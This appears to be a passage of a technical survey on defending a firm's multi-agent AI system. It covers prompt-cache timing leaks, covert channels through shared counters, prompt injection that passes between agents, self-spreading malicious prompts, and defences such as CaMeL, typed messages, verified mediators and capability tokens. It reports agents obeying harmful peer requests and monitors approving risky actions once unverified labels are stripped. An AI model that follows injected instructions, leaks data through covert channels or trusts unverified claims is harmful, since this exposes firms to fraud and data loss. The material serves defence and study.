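Each label depends on the one before it, so two prompts share cached blocks only up to the first block in which they differ. The label does not identify who sent the prompt. If one customer has recently sent a text, another customer who sends the same text gets a faster response, which reveals that someone else has used it.

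Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured how well an observer can tell from this timing whether a text was cached. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, and replayed a public record of real traffic. Their measure, the advantage, is the probability that the observer answers "cached" when the text was cached, minus the probability of the same answer when it was not. An observer who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has 1. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test gave an advantage of at least 0.98 when the server was running at up to half its capacity.

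The advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 at three quarters of capacity, largely because the server had already discarded some texts to free memory. With four servers at up to half capacity, it was 0.60 to 0.71 for texts of 1,024 tokens.

The test can only confirm a text that the observer already has in full, so it cannot reconstruct an unknown prompt. A positive result is also less reliable when the text was unlikely to be cached. Sun and Xiao estimate that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time when one candidate in 100 is cached, but only at least 14% of the time when one in 1,000 is. The leak is more serious when the list of candidates is short. In one trial, the observer knew when a user would ask a question and had to identify which of four document passages the user's assistant had looked up. The observer was right in 85 to 97% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

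Sun and Xiao also tested ways to hide the effects of a shared cache. Delaying the fast response does not work, because the server still saves processing time and serves the waiting requests sooner. Even when the original response was perfectly disguised, the advantage stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. Random delays helped, but they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server.

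The effective fix is to add a secret value, called a salt, to the first block:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens in block 0)

Since every later label depends on the first, prompts with different salts share no cached data, and each customer in effect has a private cache. The server must therefore process the same text again for each customer, which took about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and 300 milliseconds for 4,096 on the hardware that Sun and Xiao used.

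They also prove that no cleverer design can avoid this trade-off. Suppose that a shared cache gives an observer an advantage of at most ε, and that *k* other accounts have sent a certain text. A customer who stays within the rate limits can then gain at most

R · k · ε

from the sharing, where *R* is the range of whatever the customer cares about. If response times can vary by up to 10 seconds, one other account has sent the text and ε is 0.001, the average saving is at most 10 milliseconds. If ε is zero, the customer saves nothing. The provider can still save some energy, but the customer could only benefit from a faster response by noticing it, and an observer would notice it too.

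Commercial providers generally keep separate caches for each organisation, workspace or account. The firm's three agents use one account, so the provider may treat them as one customer. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows the real boundary should pass it to the server. The firm could put the payer in its own workspace or, if it runs vLLM itself, give each agent its own cache salt. It would lose little cache reuse, because its agents' prompts start with different standing instructions. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent for different clients would lose much more.

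### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem behind these leaks. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the program's owner. Access rights alone can't ensure this, because the program needs the data to do its work. The firm has the same problem with an agent that an outsider may have hijacked.

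Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage that the program can write and someone else can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the program's services, whose exact amount could encode a message.
- Covert channels, which were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

(Later usage is broader. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of security criteria from the 1980s, counts both storage and timing as covert channels.)

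A shared scratch folder belongs to the first group, the reader's report to the payer belongs to the second, and the timing of the prompt cache belongs to the third. Storage is the easiest to control once the designer has found all of it, but it can be hard to recognise. Lampson's example is a file lock, which stops one program from changing a file while another reads it. A program with read-only access can still send a signal by locking and unlocking the file, because other programs can see whether it is locked. Giving the program a private copy to read prevents this.

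Lampson's rule is that every program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. He considered the simpler rule of forbidding all calls to other programs impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. For agents, Lampson's rule means that a package server or memory service needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox. For the remaining channels through which information could leak, the customer can dictate what goes into them, for instance by calculating the bill, and the system can slow the program down to hide its effect on the computer's speed. Where that would be too inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry.

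### The capacity of a shared counter

The most a channel can carry is the number of bits per use times the number of uses per second:

C ≤ log₂(N) × f

*N* is the number of different values that the receiver can distinguish, and *f* is how often it can read them.

Suppose the firm's agents share an allowance of 100 requests a minute, and each can check the remaining allowance ten times a second. An outsider has hijacked both the payer, which holds a 128-bit key, and the reader, which can contact the outside world. The payer's requests change the number the reader sees, so the payer could use them to pass the key to the reader. The table gives the upper bound on this leak for several designs.

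| What the reader can see | Values (N) | Readings per second (f) | Upper bound | Minimum time for the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact number left, 0 to 100 | 101 | 10 | 66.6 bits/s | 1.9 seconds |
| Only whether any are left | 2 | 10 | 10 bits/s | 12.8 seconds |
| Whether any are left, updated every ten seconds | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 bits/s | 21 minutes |
| Only its own fixed share | 1 | 10 | 0 | Never |

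The real rates would be lower because the payer can make only 100 requests a minute and the planner's requests add noise. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably through a noisy channel, however small the sender's effect on the channel is, as long as it is not zero.

The Orange Book guideline classes covert channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth and considers those below 1 bit per second acceptable for most purposes. It also says systems should be able to log the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. The upper figure is based on the speed of computer terminals at the time, so it is a poor guide to harm today. Even at 1 bit per second, a 128-bit key would leak in about two minutes. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, adds that agents able to choose what to send could use a single bit to reveal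 the most damaging fact, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

Slowing the counter's updates makes it less useful to honest agents, who may base their plans on an outdated number. The firm would also have to delay refusals, because an immediate refusal reveals that the allowance has run out.

Fixed shares close this channel completely if each agent sees only its own count and all three have a hard limit. The payer therefore needs its own cap of 20, in addition to the earlier caps of 60 for the reader and 20 for the planner. Without it, the payer could use whatever the others left idle and so detect how busy they were.

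Separate limits can leave capacity unused. Suppose the payer needs 50 requests on payroll day while the reader is using only 15 of its 60 requests per minute. At its own limit of 20 per minute, the payer needs two and a half minutes, although 45 of the reader's requests go unused every minute. With a common pool, the payer could have finished within one minute.

Other designs accept a small leak to make better use of the resource. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, assumes that designers cannot remove every covert channel. It groups outgoing requests into fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes, so less information can be encoded in the timing of requests or the size of outputs. The firm could similarly limit leaks through its allowance by redistributing idle capacity only once an hour, choosing among four preset divisions. The reader would then learn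 at most two bits an hour from its share, so receiving the key would take at least 64 hours. On payroll day, though, the payer might have to wait up to an hour for the extra requests.

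## Messages between agents and the programs that check them

The firm needs the reader's reports to reach the payer, but a report can include text from a hostile email. That text may change what the payer does, even if the two agents are otherwise well separated.

Since instructions and data share one context window, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the model's answer as a function *F* of the instructions *p* joined to the data *d*:

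answer = F(p ‖ d)

If *d* contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection. When the reader reports to the payer, the email passes through two such steps:

payment = F(p₂ ‖ F(p₁ ‖ email))

The payer never opens the email, but its data is the output of a model that did.

Current models resist most known attacks. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) replayed 22,899 attacks that had worked against older models in a public contest, and 2.8% of them worked on gpt-5-mini. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Someone who can email the firm as often as they like is closer to the second case.

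### Trust escalation

An instruction's location affects whether a model follows it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) placed the same unsafe instruction in different files of a software project. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often in a documentation file as in a code or data file.

Agents seem to trust messages from other agents even more. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when it came from a peer agent. Anthropic calls the wider danger trust escalation. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading a web page and returning only a few facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would trust the page, because they came from inside the system, a false claim gains credibility.

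Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured a version of this that needs no attacker. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation. A model acting as a safety monitor had to approve or refuse each one. The note beside the request stated that the action was authorised. In one version the note was marked "UNVERIFIED" and named another agent as the source of the claim, and in the other it had neither. The effect of losing the mark is the difference in approval rates:

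Δ = p(approve, mark lost) − p(approve, mark visible)

Δ was 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.985 − 0.06 = 0.925 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mistral-7B had a Δ of zero only because it approved everything in both cases.

Ordinary processing can remove such marks. Models dropped the unverified status in 10–13% of cases when summarising the notes and in 36–90% when compressing them for storage in memory. After Hu ran the notes through a summariser and then a memory compressor, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky requests, up from 0–5%.

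With the mark intact, the same monitors also refused 47–100% of 16 harmless requests, and after the processing they refused none. So the mark made the monitors refuse more requests of both kinds, without helping them tell risky requests from harmless ones. When monitors were instructed to reject unverified claims, some still approved the risky requests and others refused legitimate ones. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

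Hu recommends storing the status as data attached to the claim, so that a summariser cannot reword it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) supports this with a study of how coding agents shorten long conversations. Some harnesses turn the conversation into plain text with a written label for each speaker, and a file or web page can imitate those labels. Four harnesses kept each message's role in a separate field, and none of them attributed outside text to the user. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, adds the rule that a summary of untrusted text stays untrusted, whichever agent wrote the summary.

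The firm's payer harness should therefore record "source: outside mail" beside everything the reader reports. Code can then act on the label even if the payer's model ignores it.

### How far a message can spread

An instruction that one agent sends to another may include a request to forward it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) credits *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) with first demonstrating that malicious prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent. Later experiments have measured how well such prompts survive repeated copying.

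*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested agents that kept only their files between sessions. In each session, two agents exchanged messages. A judge model counted an agent as infected if its files afterward contained both the idea being spread and directions likely to make the agent spread it. In one example, about 16% of agents were infected at the third step of the chain. If that rate held at every later meeting, an infected agent would have to meet more than six others for the number of infected agents to keep growing.

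Agents that share their work can reach many others at once. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each agent infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, enough for the infection to grow until it ran out of uninfected agents. Starting from the same three agents, the infection reached nearly every agent running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but in every simulated environment some agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna stayed uninfected.

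The spread was also very uneven. In the 12 largest runs, 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose work the most other agents read. A firm with hundreds of agents and a limited budget for checks would probably do best to check the most widely read outputs first.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tracked how contamination spread through a fixed chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Wang planted a false fact, preference or instruction only at the planner, and counted any agent's output as contaminated if it reflected what was planted. Wang ran the chain 300 times, 100 under each of three regimes. With no checks, 40% of the planner's outputs were contaminated, compared with 47% of the executor's,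 72% of the specialist's and 75% of the validator's.

So in at least 35 of those 100 runs, the last agent's output was contaminated although the planner's appeared clean. Inspecting only the first agent's output would have missed these cases. The agents shared a tool registry as well as exchanging messages, so some of the contamination may have spread through the registry.

The other two regimes checked every handover between agents:

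| Regime | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 75% | 78% |
| Comparison with reference outputs | 0% | 60% |
| Adaptive anomaly detection | 4% | 60% |

The checks stopped contamination from reaching the end of the chain but did much less to protect the agents near its start. The perfect score also depends on having reference outputs from before the contamination, so Wang calls it an upper bound. A firm that needs the agents is unlikely to have such outputs. In a separate test without references, a fresh model call that could not see the contaminated context reduced contamination by 20–79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%.

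All four agents in the chain ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The growth along the chain may also occur with other models, but testing one old model is not enough to establish that.

Paul and Nandy also used older models, in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 prompts each, and reported the highest success rate among three models. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks through documents and other tool results succeeded 43% of the time. A filter at every agent's boundary checked the format and length of each message and used a classifier to look for instructions. It reduced the success rate of attacks through documents and other tool results to 9.5%.

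The paper reports that the overall success rate of attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2% after signed messages, restricted tools and traffic monitoring were added. Its separate figures for the four categories of attack average 3.2%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. However, the prompts were fixed in advance, and the classifier is a model that an attacker could learn to evade.

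### Separate models behind a hub

A mediator is non-AI code that can block messages or actions, all of which must pass through it. The firm's check on the payer's daily total is an example.

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built IsolateGPT, an early mediator for assistants that use apps from different developers. In the usual design, one model has every app's description and data in the same context, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead the model to fetch private documents through a cloud-storage app.

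IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and context, which Wu and colleagues call a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right spoke. For example, to email a report stored in the cloud, the email spoke sends the hub a request in a fixed format because it cannot call the storage app directly. The hub passes the request on only with the user's permission and returns the file the same way.

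On a set of standard tasks, IsolateGPT provided the same functions as a version without isolation. It added less than 30% to the running time of about three quarters of the requests.

Asking users for permission may be the weakest part of this design, because a system with many agents could tire them with prompts even faster than Claude Code did. The hub controls which apps exchange information, but the receiving model still has to interpret the language in each message. If the firm allows the reader to report to the payer, the exchange is legitimate and the hub will deliver the message.

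Cheng and Tsao tested a pair of agents much like the firm's. Their reader opened emails and wrote summaries but could not send anything. Their actor could send emails but received only the reader's summary. They took the 649 attacks that had worked on a single gpt-5-mini agent with both abilities, and tried them on three other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
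| One agent, with the email put into fixed fields | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, with a free-text summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with a summary in fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. These rates probably make all three arrangements look somewhat more effective than they are, since an attack that worked once may fail on a second try even without a new defence. Cheng and Tsao also did not test attacks designed to survive the summary.

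In the version with no successful attacks, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected material. It could get through because one of the fixed fields was a free-text summary of the email's body. The actor didn't act on this material, but that depended on how the model responded, and a different attack or model might have produced another result.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes the original system roughly as follows.

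A planning model receives only the user's request. If an employee asks the firm's system to pay today's invoice from Harlow Paper, the planning model writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up Harlow's account, and sends the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. Ordinary code runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, this code checks the tags against the firm's policy.

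An instruction in the email can reach the second model, but that model cannot send instructions to the planner and can at most return a wrong amount.

Following tags through a program is called information-flow tracking. *Causality Laundering* (2026) uses a simple rule in which every tool call inherits the lowest trust level among the data that went into it:

trust(call) = min(trust of each source)

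Suppose the firm gives its own records a trust level of 2 and outside mail a level of 1. A payment that takes the account from the records and the amount from an email has a trust level of min(2, 1) = 1. If payments require level 2, the firm can never pay an emailed invoice.

It therefore needs a step that checks the amount and raises its level. *Causality Laundering* notes that this step must run outside the model, because an attacker could otherwise get the model to raise the level. It suggests granting permission to raise levels only for particular values or operations. The firm could, for example, let one piece of code raise the level of an invoice amount but not of a bank account.

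The restrictions make CaMeL somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed it, reported that with its guarantees in force it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL is least suited to tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because the planner has to write its program before the document has been read.

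*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and proves that its version keeps control-flow integrity, which roughly means that outside data cannot add new steps to a plan. The data can still influence which planned steps run, which the paper calls branch steering. For example, if the program contains "if the invoice is urgent, pay today, otherwise pay on the due date", an email that describes the invoice as urgent can cause it to be paid today.

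Branches can also hide what a value depends on. Suppose the program sets "pay today" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a deadline. When the email mentions none, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, even though it depends on the email's contents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that its system inherits this flaw from CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and the pattern of failures can reveal private information.

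Two other papers propose fixes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents, with a verified interpreter, and tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some kinds of task worked only with weaker protection, but the language requires the designer to write down each exception. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends making the interpreter take the same time whatever the private data contains, because differences in running time could leak information.

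The tags must also persist in storage. *PerMIT* discusses a test in which a tracking system treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted. Attacks succeeded in that configuration, but they would not necessarily succeed against every such system.

### Fields instead of free text

CaMeL's planner normally cannot see the content of outside data, which rules out some useful work. For example, an agent that pays invoices might need to know whether an invoice is a reminder or a first request before deciding what to do. Jacob and colleagues let such information through, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They argue that attackers cannot write their own instructions in any of these forms. They also cap the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

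They tried this on three agents. For the shopping agent, a model with no control over the purchase read each product review and gave it two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The shopping agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. For the calendar agent, the reading model turned emails into a list of preset time slots. For the software agent, it turned a bug report into a category and a list of suspicious places in the code.

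| Agent | Tasks completed without typed messages | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks without | Successful attacks with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, since a few numbers or time slots hold everything they need. The software agent lost about a third of its successes because people explain bugs in prose, and a file name and line number omit much of that explanation. Finding a good set of fields for it also took considerable trial and error. An invoice is much more like a calendar entry than a bug report, so the firm could expect to lose little.

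Some text has to pass through an agent without its model reading it. For example, a payment may need to include the supplier's own reference. The paying agent can handle the reference as an opaque variable, a placeholder that its model can pass on but not read. Ordinary code inserts the real text when it sends the payment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a similar technique for private data, in which agents work with placeholders and a trusted program fills in the values at the end. The department also lists fixed formats for handovers among the basic controls for every kind of multi-agent system, partly because they make messages easier to log and evaluate.

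*Twin Agent* (2026) uses a looser limit. One agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which carries out the task. The designer can adjust how much the hints may contain. Larger hints make the system more useful but less secure. In tests that included software repair, this design kept much of the original agent's usefulness. Unlike typed messages, the hints offer no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might fit inside one.

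### Proofs about the framework

A mediator protects the firm only if its code is correct. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that an agent framework, the software that turns a model's choices into actions, obeys a policy whatever the model chooses. They express the policy as a condition on every step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the action the model chose, *e* is the effect that leaves the system, and *s′* is the state afterwards. For the payer, the condition could require that *e* is nothing or a payment to an approved supplier, and that the day's total in *s′* is at most €5,000.

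The proof treats the model as a procedure that can return any action the interface allows, in any order. The first part shows that a simplified description of the framework satisfies Π for every possible sequence of actions. The second part shows that the detailed description starts in a matching state and that each of its steps matches a step of the simplified one. By induction, the detailed description also satisfies Π at every step.

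Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only in its workspace and use only listed tools, and it capped the number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. All of this happens during development, so the checking does not delay each message.

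The guarantee depends heavily on which actions the interface permits. If one of them is "run any command", the proof doesn't limit what the command does. The guarantee also requires every outside effect to pass through the verified code, so the firm would still need a sandbox to keep agents from reaching the network directly. The proof covers a formal description of the framework that leaves out timing, hardware faults and concurrency.

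The policy itself can be empty without anyone noticing. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, a model wrote a specification that never filled in one of its fields, so the rule about that field had nothing to forbid and every run satisfied it. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, and they conclude that a further check is necessary. The firm could guard against this by trying a payment of €5,001 and confirming that the payer's code refuses it.

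### A false amount in a valid field

Suppose the firm puts a typed mediator between the reader and the payer. Harlow Paper's real invoice is for €1,840, but the reader opens a forged copy that asks for €4,180, announces new bank details and tells whoever reads it to pay at once. In the worst case, the reader follows the forgery completely. The mediator then handles its message like this:

| Field | Values the mediator accepts | What the reader sends | What reaches the payer |
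| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice number | 1 to 100,000 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Supplier | One of 50 approved names | Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper, with the bank account from the firm's own records |
| Amount | €0.01 to €5,000.00 | €4,180.00 | €4,180.00 |
| Due date | One of the next 365 days | 30 June | 30 June |
| Anything else | Nothing | New bank details and an order to pay at once | Nothing |

The message no longer contains the order to pay or the new account. The accepted fields allow 100,000 × 50 × 500,000 × 365 different messages, or about 50 bits, enough for six characters of plain text. That is too little for a useful instruction, even if the payer's model tried to decode one.

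The false amount passes the check because €4,180 is an ordinary sum for an invoice. The money would go to Harlow's real account, so an outsider would gain little from the forgery, but the firm would overpay by €2,340. Its other suppliers might also have to wait, since only €820 of the day's €5,000 limit would remain.

The other mediators would not detect the error either. IsolateGPT's hub would deliver the message as long as it was permitted. CaMeL would tag the amount as coming from outside mail, so the firm's policy could stop the payment, but a genuine invoice would get the same tag. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness from their guarantee, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading values in valid fields. A signature on the reader's message would show who sent it and that nobody had altered it since, but *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*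 (2026) warns that neither a valid signature nor a valid format shows that a message is true.

The firm could ask a second agent to read the invoice. This would catch some misreadings but not the forgery, because both agents would read the same false amount. *PerMIT*'s rule for this situation is that repeating a claim does not count as independent support for it.

A better check would use something the firm recorded before the email arrived. If the firm keeps its purchase orders where the reader cannot change them, a few lines of code can compare €4,180 with the €1,840 on the order and hold the payment. For a bill with no purchase order, such as one for an emergency repair, someone at the firm would have to call the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the email.

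## Signed tokens that limit what an agent may do and whom it may contact

Comparing an invoice with its purchase order stops one false payment, but the paying agent still has a standing right to use the firm's bank account, and whoever steers its model can use that right in full. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, connects this with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security. Someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them, because the program applies its own rights to whatever request it receives.

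A capability token replaces the standing right with an unforgeable credential for one permitted action. In the firm, the small program that keeps the bank credentials outside the sandbox could act as a payment gateway and refuse any transfer without a matching token. The usual alternative is an access control list, in which each service records who may do what. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, prefer tokens because many agents exist only briefly and pass work to one another. With lists, someone would have to update an entry at every service each time an agent started, stopped or handed off work, whereas an agent can pass a token along with the task.

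### Signatures and keyed hashes

Tokens rely on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly work back from the short value to the original text. A keyed hash, often called a message authentication code or MAC, mixes a secret key *K* into the calculation:

tag = MAC(K, text)

Anyone who knows *K* can recompute the tag to check whether the text has changed. They can also forge valid tags for other texts.

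A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which is required to produce a signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check it. Signatures take more computation than a keyed hash, which is enough when the same service issues and checks a token. Two companies that do not fully trust each other need signatures.

### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

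Macaroons are tokens built from a chain of keyed hashes. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014) for cloud services, long before the current kind of agent, but the design suits delegation between agents well. Suppose the firm's gateway holds the key *K* and gives the planner a token that allows any payment. The planner wants the payer to settle one invoice, so it adds three restrictions:

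T₀ = MAC(K, token number)

T₁ = MAC(T₀, "supplier is Harlow Paper")

T₂ = MAC(T₁, "amount is at most €1,840")

T₃ = MAC(T₂, "before 17:00 today")

Each tag serves as the key for the next one. The planner started from T₀, so it could compute the later tags without contacting the gateway. The planner sends the payer the token number, the three restrictions in plain text and T₃, but none of the earlier tags.

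When the payer asks for a transfer, the gateway starts from *K*, recomputes the chain over the listed restrictions and compares the result with T₃. It then checks the payment against every restriction. The payer can add a fourth restriction by using T₃ as the key. It cannot remove the time limit, because it would need to present T₂, which it cannot compute from T₃. Adding a looser limit has no effect, because a payment must satisfy both "at most €5,000" and "at most €1,840".

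All of this depends on the payer never seeing T₀. If the planner saves its own token in a memory store that the payer can search, the payer can start again from the unrestricted version.

A restriction can also require proof from another service, such as the firm's purchasing system. The planner picks a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it into the restriction. The first copy is encrypted along with the condition "the purchase order matches", and only the purchasing system can read it. The second is encrypted under the current tag, which the gateway can recompute. The payer sends the first copy to the purchasing system, which checks the order and returns a second macaroon, built from the fresh key, as proof. Before sending the proof on, the payer ties it to the payment token by hashing the two tags together, so a dishonest recipient cannot reuse it elsewhere. The gateway decrypts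 the second copy of the key to verify the proof, without contacting the purchasing system.

Only the issuing service can check an ordinary macaroon, since the check requires *K*. Harlow Paper could not verify one that the firm's gateway had issued, though it could verify the public-key variant that Birgisson and colleagues outline. Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular user or machine. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, also objects that the format has no formal standard and that developers do not much like the library that serves as one.

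### AGENTCAP's delegation rule

AGENTCAP, which Suresh and Gao (2026) describe in *AGENTCAP*, uses signatures instead of keyed hashes. A policy engine outside the model signs a token for a particular agent and session, naming one action and one resource. A gateway then checks the token before each tool call. An agent that holds a token can delegate it, provided that the new token (marked with a prime) satisfies five conditions:

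a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the planner holds a token for five bank transfers and delegates part of it to the payer:

| Part of the token | Planner | Payer | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action (a) | Write | Write | Same |
| Resource (r) | Bank transfers | Bank transfers | Same |
| Calls allowed (b) | 5 | 1 | No larger |
| Expiry (e) | 12:00 | 11:45 | No later |
| Further delegations (d) | 2 | 1 | Strictly smaller |

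The payer could delegate once more, with *d* at 0, and the chain would end there. The gateway follows the chain from the payer's token back to the one the policy engine signed, checking each token's signature, the five conditions and whether anyone has revoked it. It also refuses a token from another session, so an agent working on a different task cannot use it. The conditions compare each token only with its parent, so they do not by themselves cap what several sub-agents spend together.

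Because the action and resource must stay the same, the planner cannot narrow "bank transfers" to "bank transfers to Harlow Paper", as it could with a macaroon. AGENTCAP's policy engine controls the details of a payment instead. Its sample banking policy allows one transfer per token, within 30 seconds, and only if the agent has already obtained permission to look up the balance in the same session. The engine also blocks any payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as an email, and not in the user's request or another trusted source.

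This check would stop the forged bank details in Harlow's invoice but not the false amount of €4,180, because the sample policy checks only the recipient's origin. Suresh and Gao describe the check as part of issuing a token. A firm that delegates tokens should therefore make sure the check also runs when the payer makes a call with a delegated token.

Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8. A refused or anomalous call multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. After three anomalies the score is 0.274, and AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's tokens and sandboxes the agent.

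The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a transfer, so a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, would block all payments until the payer had produced 79 normal outcomes. An outsider who got the payer to attempt one forbidden call could stop the firm from paying anyone for some time. Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings, and every legitimate request went through, but each trial contained only one.

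### What AGENTCAP's tests measured

Suresh and Gao ran two benchmarks of injected instructions, AgentDojo with 949 attacks and InjecAgent with 1,054. They wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and user tasks and did not change them afterward.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
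| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

When there was no attack, the defence lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only sought a misleading text answer, which a check on tool calls cannot catch. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. These gaps would also exist with GPT-5.4, so the model itself is probably part of the reason no attacks succeeded there. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Suresh and Gao leave tests against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

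These benchmarks mainly test the policy engine. There is much less evidence on delegation. Across two controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since checking a chain of three delegations took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

### Whose authority counts in a chain

Many policy engines consider only the most recent caller. When the planner asks the payer to act, such an engine sees the payer and applies the payer's rights. Tallam proposes using the rights that everyone in the chain has in common:

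effective rights = rights of the user ∩ rights of the planner ∩ rights of the payer

If an employee may approve up to €2,000, the planner up to €5,000 and the payer up to €10,000, the payment can be at most €2,000. If the reader, which has no right to pay anyone, delegates a payment to the payer, the intersection of their permissions is empty and the request fails. This prevents the confused deputy problem as long as the system records the reader's message as a delegation. If the message arrives as ordinary information and the payer then acts on the planner's earlier request, the reader does not appear in the delegation chain, so its lack of payment rights does not block the payment.

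Subramanian and Sengupta describe a longer chain of tokens for booking a holiday. The user gives a coordinating agent a token with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token with a budget of $1,500 that allows it to hold seats but not buy them. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the tokens for holding and issues new ones for buying, with exact amounts. If the user revokes the coordinator's token, an airline that follows the chain upward will find that the flight agent's token is also invalid.

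Subramanian and Sengupta bind each token to an agent's identity. The airline sends the agent a random text, which the agent signs with its private key to prove that it is the token's intended holder. A separate process called a credential wallet holds the key and signs on the agent's behalf, so the key, like the firm's bank credentials, stays out of the model's reach. An injected instruction might still get the model to request a signature, but the wallet has its own rules about what it will sign. Subramanian and Sengupta advise giving the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker cannot learn the rules by trial and error. They propose this design but report no measurements of it.

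### SAGA's control over who may contact an agent

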